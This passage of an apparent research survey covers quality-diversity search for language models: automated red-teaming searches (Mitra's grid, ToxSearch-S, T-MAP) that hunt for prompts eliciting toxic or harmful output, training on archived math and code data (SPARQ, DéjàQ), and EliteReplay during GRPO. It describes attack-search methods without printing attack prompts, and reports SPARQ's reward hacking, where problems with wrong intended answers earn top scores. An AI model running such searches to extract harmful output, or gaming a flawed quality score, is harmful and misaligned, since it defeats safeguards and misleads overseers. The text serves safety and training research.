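The quality scores are a more serious limitation. Mitra's judge only checks for phrases that signal a refusal, and a manual check of 50 responses found that it misclassified about 12%. Every prompt also used the same placeholder, "something harmful", instead of a specific request. A high score means that the model appeared willing to comply, not that it gave dangerous help. Every strategy's best score against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.4, for an ambiguous response, so the search had little to improve on.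 Mitra doesn't claim that a larger search would also fail.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares successive versions of Google's Gemma models with a similar grid. It replaces prompt length with the category of harm, draws on 400 specific harmful behaviors and uses a language model as the judge. These changes address several weaknesses in Mitra's study. But the same 8-billion-parameter judge both guides the searches and scores the results. If it overrates responses written in one model's style, that model will look less safe than it is. An independent judge would make the ranking more convincing.

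*T-MAP* (2026) extends the grid of risks and styles from chat to agents that can use software tools. The judge examines the agent's whole sequence of actions to see whether it caused the harm, since a harmful outcome can depend on several tool calls.

### Searching without a grid

All these searches depend on someone choosing the categories, so an unfamiliar kind of attack may not fit any cell. Speciation is an older alternative from evolutionary research, in which the search groups similar candidates as it runs. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) uses speciation to find prompts that lead a model to write toxic text. In its method, ToxSearch-S, the best prompt in each species is the leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if it is close enough, and otherwise goes into a reserve where new species can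 form. The distance depends mostly on the prompt's meaning, but also on the kinds of toxicity in the response.

Shelar and Desell compared ToxSearch-S with RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming, in seven runs of 1,000 evaluations each. The target was Llama 3.1 8B. The highest toxicity reached didn't differ significantly between the two methods. They compared variety using the 50 most toxic prompts from each run. RainbowPlus's prompts were farther apart on average, while ToxSearch-S's formed more clusters.

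These results are compatible because average distance and the number of clusters measure different things. A cluster had to contain several prompts close together, so 50 unrelated prompts would have a large average distance but no clusters, while five groups of ten near-copies would form five clusters. More clusters can therefore mean more kinds of attack, but only if the isolated prompts don't matter.

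The study also aimed to make the search faster. Generating and testing prompts takes most of the time, so Shelar and Desell spread this work across several processes while one process kept track of the species. The median run took 12.8 hours with sequential execution, 7.0 hours with two workers and 4.0 hours with four. Adding workers didn't reliably change peak toxicity. Runs with four workers ended with more species, but the best prompts in those species weren't reliably more toxic.

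More species do not necessarily mean more variety, and neither do more full cells. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, examined this by changing how the search forms species. They compared prompts either by meaning, using embeddings, or by implication, using a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. They grouped the prompts either around leaders or by linking neighbors. Linking can produce long chains, so if prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can end up in one species even if A and C have little in common.

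In a test on 3,139 existing prompts, linking prompts by meaning produced 167 species, with 1.7% of their members off topic. Linking them by implication produced ten species, with 80.6% of members off topic and 96% of the grouped prompts in one species. Shelar and Desell then ran each version of the search ten times against Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 evaluations per run.

| Comparison | Grouping | Median number of species | Median score of the top 50 prompts |
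|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Around leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Meaning | Linking neighbors | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Around leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Linking neighbors | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No species | – | 0.60 |

The version with two species reached the same median score as the version with 55, and the version with the most species scored lower than both. Scores varied so much between runs that the advantage of linking over leaders could be due to chance. In every version, the top 50 prompts became more alike as the search went on, and having more species did not reliably prevent this.

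The two versions with a median score of 0.80 differed in how many topics their best prompts covered. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, linking by meaning produced 21 species on 20 topics. Linking by implication left 70 high-scoring prompts outside any species, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with the same starting prompt.

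## Fine-tuning on archived data

Developers can fine-tune a model on an archive of attacks to teach it to refuse them. They can also fine-tune a model on archived stories, programs or math problems, hoping it will write more varied answers or handle a wider range of tasks. What the model learns depends partly on how often each kind of text appears in the training data, and an archive changes those proportions a great deal.

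### How an archive changes the proportions

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to the same request, 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. An archive with one cell for each kind holds one elite of each. If developers fine-tune the model on the three elites with equal weight, the rarest kind makes up a third of the training data instead of a hundredth.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce

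$$L = -\sum_{y} q(y)\log \pi(y),$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of the training examples that belong to kind $y$. The loss is lowest when $\pi(y) = q(y)$, so a model that fitted this data perfectly would give each kind of answer a third of the time. Mixing the archive with ordinary samples from the model has a milder effect.

| Kind of answer | Model's own output | Archive only | 20% archive, 80% own output |
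|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 33% | 79% |
| Less common | 9% | 33% | 14% |
| Rare | 1% | 33% | 7% |
| Equally common kinds ($e^H$) | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

This flattening is useful when the original frequencies reflect the model's tendencies more than users' needs. Few users who ask for a metaphor about time would want a river four times out of five. Flattening also makes sense when failing on a rare kind of text can do serious harm, as with attacks. But some tasks depend on the frequencies, such as simulating replies to an opinion poll, where the model should give the common reply most often. Flattening can also backfire when a kind of text is rare because it is hard to write well, since a third of the training data would then consist of a poor example.

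The new proportions also depend on the grid. If the user had split the common kind into eight cells, the archive would hold ten elites, and eight of them would be the common kind.

Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, describe two broad aims in selecting training data, matching a target distribution and diversifying the data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give a reason to care about matching. They prove that a model's error on the target task is at most

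$$2C\,\Delta_{\text{TV}}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}}) + \text{sampling error},$$

where $C$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the target distribution and that of the generated data. If the target really has proportions of 90%, 9% and 1%, its distance from the flattened data is 0.57. The first term is then 1.13 times the largest possible loss, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. It doesn't follow that the model would do badly, because this is only an upper limit.

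The example concerns different answers to one request. When the cells hold different math problems, as in the largest experiments on archived training data, flattening gives the model more practice with rare kinds of problem, but it doesn't directly teach the model to vary its answer to any one problem.

### Searching for varied math problems

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) used QD search to write math problems for training. The search started from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition-style questions. A language model, Gemma-2-27B in the main experiments, was given a problem with its solution and wrote a new problem and solution. The student model trained on these new problems was the smaller Gemma-2-9B, which the team had already fine-tuned on the original problems.

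The student's results determine a new problem's quality. The student tries the problem 16 times, and the solve-rate $s$ is the share of attempts whose final answer matches the one the writer intended. Then

$$f = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0.1 \le s \le 0.9,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With 16 attempts, a problem is usable only if between 2 and 14 of them match. A problem with 2 matches gets the highest possible score, 0.875, and one with 14 gets 0.125. The upper limit removes trivial problems, and the lower limit removes problems the student can't solve at all, often because they make no sense.

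The descriptor is the combination of skills that the solution requires, such as algebra with polynomial factoring. A language model chooses up to three skills from a list of the 100 most common in the original problems. Each combination, or skill-set, is a cell.

Havrilla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the parent problems:

| Variant | Possible parents | Choice of parent |
|---|---|---|
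| Static uniform | Original problems only | All problems equally likely |
| Static diverse | Original problems only | Random skill-set, then a random problem from it |
| Dynamic uniform | Highest-quality problems so far | All problems equally likely |
| Dynamic diverse | Highest-quality problems so far in each skill-set | Random skill-set, then a random problem from it |

The dynamic diverse variant is a QD search similar to MAP-Elites, but it keeps several problems in each cell. The static uniform variant only generates variations on the original problems, so it serves as the baseline.

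Each variant generated 320,000 problems. The training set consisted of all the usable ones, paired with the student's successful solutions. Common skill-sets therefore still contributed more problems than rare ones, unlike in the flat archive of the opening example. Easy problems also contributed more examples, up to 14 each, compared with 2 for the hardest.

| Measure | Before | Static uniform | Dynamic diverse |
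|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-sets among usable problems | – | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| Accuracy on MATH | 38% | 47% | 44% |

The QD search produced the most varied training set but the weaker model. This is not very surprising on MATH, because the test questions resemble the original problems. The static uniform variant stays close to those problems, while the additional skill-sets provide practice that the test may rarely require.

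AIME, an American math competition, was a harder test, and the team had no training problems for it. Training on static uniform data raised the share of problems solved at least once in 96 attempts from 20% to 25%. The dynamic diverse model again did worse than the static uniform one, although variety should have been more useful here.

The QD search also showed no advantage in two smaller experiments. In one, which started from only 700 original problems and generated 10,000, the static uniform variant reached 40% on MATH and the dynamic diverse variant reached 39%. In the other, a version of the QD search with no fixed list of skills reached 43% on MATH and 21% on AIME.

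### Why the QD search produced a weaker model

Havrilla and colleagues suspect reward hacking. A problem can have a low solve-rate because it is hard or because the intended answer is wrong, and the quality score is the same either way. One of their examples asks for a quadratic polynomial with real coefficients that has $-2i$ as a root and a constant term of 5. The intended solution correctly finds $x^2 + 4$ but then adds 5 to get $x^2 + 9$, which satisfies neither condition. A correct answer is $\frac{5}{4}x^2 + 5$. The student's answer matched the wrong one in 2 of 16 attempts, so the problem got the highest possible quality score.

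To see how common such mistakes are, the team had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve about 1,000 generated problems. The intended answer differed from Gemini's more often on problems with lower solve-rates. The dynamic variants select for low solve-rates, so they keep many flawed problems as parents. According to Havrilla and colleagues, these parents then produce more flawed problems.

There is good evidence for selection but weaker evidence for inheritance. In a follow-up, the team wrote 16 variations on each labeled problem and compared the offspring of valid and flawed parents with similar solve-rates. In both groups, about 28% of the offspring had a quality score of zero, and average scores were similar. This doesn't rule out inheritance, because the comparison used the same quality score that fails to detect flaws. A direct test would check the offspring's answers.

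It is also unclear how much the flaws harm training. In a separate experiment with 32,768 examples, a training set with an average quality of 0.8 led to a MATH score more than 2.5 points higher than one with an average of 0.2, although harder problems are more often flawed.

A simpler explanation is that the QD search gave the student fewer usable problems to learn from. Each of the four variants generated 320,000 problems, of which about 80,000 were usable on average. Havrilla and colleagues elsewhere report about 150,000 usable problems out of 300,000 for the static uniform variant. If both figures are right, the other three variants averaged fewer than 60,000. Tripling the number of generated problems raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points, so the difference in usable problems might explain around half of the 3-point gap. Training every variant's model on the same number of examples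 would show whether this explanation is right.

### Choosing varied problems afterwards

In a second experiment, Havrilla and colleagues controlled the size of the training set. They took the usable problems from the static uniform variant, kept one successful solution for each, and selected training sets of 4,096 to 32,768 examples. One filter maximized the number of different skills and then picked problems evenly from the chosen skill-sets. Another favored hard problems, a third combined both aims, and random selection was the baseline.

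This time variety helped on AIME. With 32,768 examples and 96 attempts per problem, the model trained on the most varied selection solved 25% of the problems at least once, compared with 19% for the random selection. The advantage became clear only with about 16 or more attempts. On MATH, selecting for difficulty helped more than selecting for variety. Combining the two worked best overall and reached 45.5% on MATH, 1.5 points below the best result from about 500,000 examples.

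Unlike the QD search, the filter doesn't use flawed problems as parents, and it selects from a large existing pool, so variety doesn't reduce the number of examples. It also comes closer to the flattening in the opening example, because it samples the skill-sets evenly. Flattening should help more on AIME, which differs from the original problems, than on MATH, which resembles them.

But the varied selection only matched the 25% achieved with the much larger static uniform training set, so the gain is in data efficiency. An AIME exam has 15 problems, so unless the benchmark pools many years of exams, a difference of 6 percentage points is only a few problems, and repeating the training could give a different result.

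### Problems that change as the model learns

SPARQ generates all its problems before the final training begins, so a problem that is hard at first may be easy by the end. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, update the archive while the model trains. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored better than the rest. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. A problem's quality is therefore its learnability,

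$$\ell = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the chance that the current model solves it. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, for a problem the model solves half the time. A problem it solves one time in eight gets only 0.11, although SPARQ would prefer that problem to the other. Learnability should therefore be less attractive to problems with wrong answers, which the model seldom matches.

Each cell corresponds to a setting for word problems, such as professional life or recreation. The model being trained also rewrites the problems. It can move a problem to a new setting, add an irrelevant sentence or change the math. In one example, it turned a question about a bank of fog covering a city into one about fog in a scientific experiment, with the same numbers and answer.

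Röpke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way, starting from templates for school-level word problems. They trained one baseline on random problems from the templates. For another, they used the same evolving archive but filled it only with fresh problems from the templates, not rewrites.

| Training | School-level problems | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
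| No further training | 88.0% | 77.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| Random template problems | 85.4% | 63.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| Archive without rewriting | 87.6% | 64.2% | 46.4% | 63.2% |
| DéjàQ, new settings only | 94.1% | 84.1% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| DéjàQ, all rewrites | 94.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% | 69.6% |

DéjàQ scored far above both trained baselines, but those ended up worse than the model was before this training, so the original model is a fairer comparison. DéjàQ improved on it by about 6 points on school-level problems and on those with one extra clause, well outside the margins of error. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, the gain from all rewrites was 1.6 points, with a margin of about 4 points on each score. The choice of questions alone would produce a margin that large on a 500-question test, so the reported margin apparently doesn't include differences between training runs.

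The experiment doesn't isolate the archive's contribution either. The archive performed poorly without rewriting, so rewriting clearly matters. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on rewritten problems that no archive had selected, so the improvement could come from rewriting alone. The archive's only axis is also superficial, since moving a problem from an office to a playground leaves the math unchanged.

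Invalid problems were common here too. Röpke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check the answers. Before training, 22% of the problems were invalid when the model changed only the setting, and 44% when it used all three kinds of rewrite. After training, the figures were 36% and 37%. Problems with high learnability were less likely to be invalid for the untrained model, as intended, but more likely to be invalid for the trained models. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger model has solved most of the valid problems it can write, so the invalid ones appear to be the best challenge.

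Another experiment examined whether flaws accumulate from parent to offspring. The team rewrote 200 problems ten times in a row without selection, and the share of invalid problems did not rise with the number of rewrites. Some chains of rewrites ended early because the model produced unreadable output, which makes the later problems look better than they should. Still, the result suggests that selecting flawed problems is a greater danger than repeated rewriting.

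### Programs from an evolved archive

Guo and colleagues compared two archives more directly. They fine-tuned one copy of CodeLlama-7B, a small coding model, on 500 programs found by QD-LLM, their search over prompt embeddings, and another copy on 500 programs found by QDAIF. On held-out problems from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming tasks, the QD-LLM copy solved 68.2% and the QDAIF copy solved 63.0%. Guo and colleagues describe this difference of 5.2 percentage points as 8.3% higher accuracy, which is the relative gain.

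This comparison used equal numbers of programs, a strength that the main SPARQ comparison lacked. But Guo and colleagues don't give CodeLlama-7B's accuracy before fine-tuning, so training on either archive could have raised accuracy, or training on one could have lowered it. They also don't say how many problems they held out or how many times they repeated the training. Even if the test had included all 164 tasks, a difference of 5.2 points would amount to only eight or nine tasks.

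The programs may also have differed in more than variety. QD-LLM's archives had higher QD scores as well as higher coverage, and its 500 programs might have been clearer or come from a better mix of tasks. A test of variety would compare 500 varied programs with 500 similar ones from the same archive, all of them correct and spread over the same tasks.

The archive was also useful without any training. Guo and colleagues counted how many kinds of unusual input, such as empty lists or negative numbers, the archived programs revealed for each of 50 functions. QD-LLM's programs revealed an average of 4.2 kinds per function, compared with 3.1 for QDAIF's. A developer who wants varied programs for testing can therefore use the archive directly.

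### When varied data is worse than real data

Experiments without a QD search provide more controlled evidence on variety. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, created seven training sets of equal size for each of two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They made the question sets less varied by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others, and the story sets more varied by giving the LLM that wrote them a longer list of topics. They then fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured their loss on real examples.

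On both tasks, the loss generally fell as variety increased, but training on the same amount of real data always gave a lower loss. For the questions, even the most varied generated set covered only a small part of the range of the real ones. The generated sets of stories were more varied than the real stories but still gave a higher loss. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the distributions of generated and real stories. By their measure, this difference grew with variety, from 2.45 for the least varied set to 3.02 for the most varied. For the questions, it never exceeded about 0.01.

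Adding generated data to real data gave less consistent results. With about 2,200 real questions, adding generated ones usually helped, but the 1-billion-parameter model got worse when generated questions made up 80% of the total. The less varied generated questions helped more than the more varied ones. With 2,000 real stories, performance fell as the share of generated stories increased. Replacing even 10% of a larger real dataset with generated examples raised the loss on both tasks.

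These results are a warning against adding variety for its own sake, but the measure of success, loss, favors imitation. A low loss means the model assigns a high probability to the real texts. A model that had learned to write good stories of unusual kinds would do badly, because the real dataset contains few such stories. The measure of variety, the share of five-word sequences that were unique, also reveals little about differences in plot or genre.

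Havrilla and colleagues conclude in their survey that data quality mostly improves performance on tasks that resemble the training data, while variety mostly helps on unfamiliar ones. In one study they review, researchers trained models on over 1,600 types of instruction. Training on more types improved performance on types the models had not seen, but using more than 64 examples per type made little difference. In another study, varied data helped with the hardest requests but didn't improve the average result.

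The survey dates from 2024 and draws on studies that define quality and variety in different ways, so this is a rule of thumb. But it fits SPARQ's filtering experiment, where variety helped on AIME and difficulty helped on MATH.

### Filling gaps without an archive

Li and colleagues look for gaps in the training data by examining the language model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features. A feature often responds to a recognizable topic or pattern. One feature they found responds to questions about robbery, and another responds to requests for help cheating on a test.

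The method compares a small starting dataset with a large collection of texts relevant to the task. GPT-4o mini first decides which features matter for the task. If $F_{\text{target}}$ is the set of relevant features that appear in the large collection, and $F_{\text{data}}$ the set of those that also appear in the training data, then the feature activation coverage is

$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{target}}|}.$$

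This is similar to an archive's coverage, with features in place of cells, except that a text can activate many features but belongs to only one cell.

For each missing feature, a language model writes several texts from a description of the feature. The method picks one text that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and shows both to the language model as examples. The language model then writes new texts, and the method keeps those that activate the feature strongly enough. This resembles directed mutation followed by a check on the result.

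Li and colleagues tested the method on detecting toxic requests, predicting human preferences, steering a model's behavior and following instructions. It beat all seven rival data-generation methods on every task. On toxicity detection, the score rose from 39.0 to 62.6 out of 100, compared with 58.8 for the best rival and 49.6 for training on the full human-labeled dataset. But the gain depends on the setup, since the same model reached only 49.1 in a separate comparison of model families.

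For toxicity detection, feature coverage and the final score had a correlation of 0.95. This doesn't prove that coverage caused the improvement, because the datasets also differed in other ways. In a more convincing controlled experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the number of generated texts at 200 and spread them over 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. The score rose with each increase in coverage, so covering more features was better than having more examples of fewer features.

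Variety can help here, though it hurt in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, because the method adds only relevant features that appear in texts from the target task. The new data is therefore unlikely to drift far from what the model needs. Like an archive, though, the method ignores frequencies, so a feature that appears once in the large collection counts as much as one that appears a thousand times. Matching the frequencies too would be better under the theorem that Li and colleagues use to justify the method.

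Its success on these tasks may not extend to math. Li and colleagues report less promising early results on math and programming benchmarks, and suggest that features from a single layer of the model can't capture complex reasoning. SPARQ's skill-sets describe a solution more directly, but they depend on labels from a language model.

### Variety in the trained model's answers

Nearly all these experiments measure how well the trained model performs, which can improve even as its answers become more alike. A model that learns to solve a wider range of problems might still solve each one the same way every time. SPARQ's AIME result comes closer to measuring variety, because the advantage appeared only with repeated attempts, but pass@k doesn't count how many different methods the model used.

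The survey describes an experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model for several rounds on the same school-level math problems. Pass@1 and pass@100 both rose quickly at first. Pass@100 then peaked and began to fall while pass@1 kept improving, so the model gained less from additional attempts. The survey also reports that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training on solutions that reach the answer in different ways raised the chance of success over repeated attempts. Varied training data can therefore help, but too many rounds of training may undo the benefit.

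An archive with one elite per cell is especially prone to this problem. In the opening example, the common kind of answer may have included thousands of different texts before training. A model that fitted the three elites perfectly would give all three kinds equally often, but it would produce only one text of each kind. A reader would find its answers far less varied than before, even though they would score higher on the archive's measure of diversity. Keeping several different texts in each cell and stopping training before the model memorizes them should reduce the risk.

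## Replaying an archive during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on an archive can make a model's answers more varied, but developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, which can narrow them again. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) therefore uses the archive during reinforcement learning. It collects varied correct answers before training and keeps training the model on them while the model also learns from its own attempts. Unlike SPARQ's archive of different math problems, this one can hold several answers to the same question, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of whether one model can keep the variety of a population.

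### How GRPO narrows a model

EliteReplay builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and that *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as a cornerstone of training models to reason. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then compares the response with the rest of its group:

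$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the response more or less probable, and how strongly. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

Suppose a program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. If four of eight responses are correct, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If three of the correct responses use strategy A and one uses strategy B, training reinforces A three times and B once, although both strategies work.

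*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains why such a lead tends to grow. The reward doesn't favor either strategy, but the more common one appears in more responses, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes even more common. A strategy that the model uses 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight responses. When it doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement and tends to lose probability to the strategies that do.

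Lochab and colleagues tested this on a toy policy with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability exactly. Even when all three started equally likely, GRPO concentrated probability on one of them at random.

### Searching for correct answers before training

Moussa and colleagues trained a model to turn questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. In one example, the query must return the names of the friends of a student called Kyle. One query can look up Kyle's ID, then his friends' IDs, and then their names, with each lookup nested inside the next. Another query can join the tables of students and friendships and filter the result. A program checks each query by running it and comparing its result with a reference query's.

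The training data was 5,000 questions from BIRD, a collection based on real databases. For 1,000 of them, Moussa and colleagues ran a version of MAP-Elites that keeps a separate small archive for each question. The model that writes the candidates is Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the same one that later goes through reinforcement learning. Its parameters stay frozen during the search, which has four steps:

1. **Start.** The base model writes eight queries for each question, and the program discards the wrong ones. From examples of the correct queries, a second language model, the labeler, draws up a list of 24 general approaches.
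2. **Select.** The search picks a suitable approach that is missing from the question's archive. It also picks a correct query as a parent, preferably one that uses a different approach.
3. **Mutate.** The base model receives the question, the approach and the parent, and writes a new query.
4. **Insert.** If the new query is correct, it goes into the cell for the approach it actually uses. There it fills an empty cell or replaces a longer query.

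The last three steps produce 64 more candidates per question. A query's descriptor combines the approach the labeler assigns to it with structural features that ordinary software extracts, such as joins and subqueries. Quality depends first on whether the query is correct and then, among correct queries, on how short it is. The labeler may misclassify a query, but only queries that pass the program's check can enter the archive.

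Of the 72,000 candidates, 38,139 were correct, and they filled 2,708 cells, up from 1,132 after the first eight queries per question. Any additional sampling would have produced some of that growth, so Moussa and colleagues built a comparison archive from 72,000 ordinary samples for the same questions. They took 1,500 correct queries from each archive for training. Among questions with at least two queries in each set, a pair of queries used different strategies 66.2% of the time in the searched set and 45.5% in the ordinary set.

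The 1,500 searched queries cover 780 questions, an average of fewer than two queries per question, which is too few to teach the model every way of answering any one question. Training on them can still keep many approaches in use if the model applies what it learns from one question to others.

### Adding replay to GRPO

Training then combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}, \qquad \mu = 0.05,$$

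$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{E}} \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is a batch of archived queries $y$ with their questions $x$, and $|y|$ is the length of a query in tokens. Dividing by length keeps long queries from counting more than short ones. The replay loss is an ordinary fine-tuning loss with a small weight.

In each of 100 steps, the model generates eight responses to each of 128 questions and also trains on 128 archived queries. The sampling balances questions and their cells, so a question with many elites doesn't dominate. Over the run, the model trains on each archived query eight or nine times on average. The archive doesn't change during training, and the finished model answers without it.

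A weight of 5% can have a large effect because the GRPO reward doesn't favor one correct strategy over another. Imagine a question with two strategies that always work, each represented by one archived query. A model that uses the first 99% of the time earns the same reward as one that uses each half the time. Ignoring the division by length, the replay loss for the lopsided model is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01) \approx 2.31,$$

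compared with 0.69 for the even split. In this idealized case, the even split gives the lowest combined loss for any positive $\mu$. Replay also pushes hardest towards queries that the model has almost stopped writing, which GRPO would seldom sample. Real training is less tidy, since the model must generalize from a few exact queries and the small weight has to compete with random drift.

### Counting strategies instead of successes

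To see whether the model keeps different strategies, Moussa and colleagues use a measure called U@k, the expected number of different correct strategies among $k$ sampled answers. If $c_s$ of $n$ samples are correct and use strategy $s$, then

$$U@k = \sum_s \left[1 - \binom{n-c_s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer using strategy $s$.

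Suppose two of four samples are correct by strategy A, one is correct by strategy B and one is wrong. These form six pairs, each with at least one correct answer, so pass@2 is 1. Strategy A appears in five of the pairs and strategy B in three, so U@2 is 5/6 + 3/6 ≈ 1.33. If all three correct samples used strategy A, pass@2 would still be 1, but U@2 would fall to 1.

Strategy retention measures the share of the base model's strategies that survive training. If the base model's correct samples for a question use strategies A, B, C and D, and the trained model's use A, C and E, retention is 50%. The new strategy E doesn't count. The measure averages over questions for which the base model found at least two correct strategies.

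Software determines the strategies from each query's syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the query fit together. It ignores the labeler's approach names, so a model can't score well just because the labeler gave similar queries different names. But many of the features the software uses, including joins, subqueries and set operations, also define the archive's cells. The measure therefore somewhat favors EliteReplay, which searched for variety in those features.

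Some of the differences it counts are also minor. For example, on a test question that asks for professionals who have never treated a dog, a query can count as a separate strategy just because it contains an unnecessary join.

### Results on database questions

Moussa and colleagues compared EliteReplay with plain GRPO and three methods meant to preserve variety or pass@k. MaxRL gives more weight to hard questions. DPH-F keeps the model close to the base model on questions it already answers reliably, and SetPO adds a reward for variety within each group. All five methods used the same BIRD training questions and ran for 100 steps.

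The tests used 128 samples per question on 1,534 new BIRD questions, 1,034 Spider questions on other databases, and 500 ambiguous AmbiQT questions. The best competing method can differ from row to row.

| Measure | Base model | Best rival | EliteReplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, pass@128 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| BIRD, U@128 | – | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| BIRD, strategies retained | 100% | 39% | 62% |
| Spider, pass@128 | – | 86.9% | 93.2% |
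| Spider, U@128 | – | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Spider, strategies retained | 100% | 37% | 60% |
| AmbiQT, both readings covered | 37.0% | 14.2% | 27.0% |

Every method raised pass@1 on BIRD from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%. Plain GRPO lowered pass@128 to 67.9%, below the base model's, and its U@128 was only 3.0. Oh and colleagues' comparison of published models mixed the effect of reinforcement learning with that of other post-training. Here the base model and the plain GRPO model differ only in GRPO training, so GRPO must have caused the drop in pass@128.

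On BIRD, EliteReplay and MaxRL are practically tied in pass@128. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is about 17 questions, and Moussa and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. The difference in U@128 is much larger, 9.1 against 6.2, and measuring only pass@128 would have missed it.

The comparison with the base model is harder to interpret. EliteReplay's U@k on BIRD matched or exceeded the base model's for up to 64 samples. But EliteReplay answers correctly about twice as often, which gives it more chances to produce another correct strategy. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out this problem and propose a measure that considers only correct answers:

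$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2,$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. This is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers use different solutions.

The two measures can rank models in opposite ways. Suppose one model answers correctly only 20% of the time but uses five strategies equally often. Another always answers correctly but uses one strategy 80% of the time and four others 5% of the time each. With 16 samples, U@16 is about 2.4 for the first model and 3.2 for the second, although their PCMD values are 0.8 and 0.35. EliteReplay's correct answers could therefore be less varied than the base model's even where its U@k is higher. This is less of a problem when comparing EliteReplay with the other methods on BIRD, because their accuracy was similar.

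Random sampling limits measured retention even when the model hasn't changed. If a strategy has a 1 in 128 chance of appearing in each answer, the same model has only a 63% chance of producing it in a new set of 128. Moussa and colleagues don't report how much a second set of samples from the base model would retain, so 62% retention doesn't mean that training destroyed the other 38%. The competing methods are subject to the same limit and retained only 34% to 39% on BIRD.

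The ambiguous questions provide a test that doesn't depend on syntax trees. One asks for the average earnings across all poker players, but the database contains both individual earnings and a stored average, so a query could calculate the average or look it up. For each question, Moussa and colleagues checked whether 128 samples included a correct query for each reading. The base model covered both readings for 37.0% of questions, EliteReplay for 27.0%, the best competing method for 14.2%, and plain GRPO for 4.2%. Replay therefore preserved more useful variety than the other training methods, but training still reduced it.

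Replay may also help the model keep unrelated skills. On MATH-500, the SQL-trained EliteReplay model scored 35.5% pass@1, up from the base model's 28.3%, while three of the four comparison models fell to between 25% and 27%. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay acts as rehearsal and limits forgetting, but they didn't test this explanation.

### How much the QD search contributes

Unlike plain GRPO, EliteReplay keeps a varied archive and continues to replay it. Moussa and colleagues did further training runs on BIRD to separate the effects of these two differences.

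| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | U@16 | U@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 52–56% | 67.9% | – | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the QD archive, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the QD archive | 52.5% | 74.8% | 3.0 | 9.1 |

Fine-tuning on the archive before GRPO had almost no lasting effect on variety. The fine-tuned model reached a pass@128 of 74.6%, but its pass@1 was no higher than 37%. GRPO then raised pass@1 to 56.9%, while pass@128 fell to 68.5% and U@128 ended at 3.0, the same as without the archive. Fine-tuning changes the model's starting point, but GRPO doesn't reward the model for keeping the rarer strategies.

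Continued replay of ordinary correct samples raised U@128 from 3.0 to 7.4, and replaying the QD archive raised it further to 9.1. By these figures, replay itself accounts for about 72% of the gain and the QD search for the other 28%.

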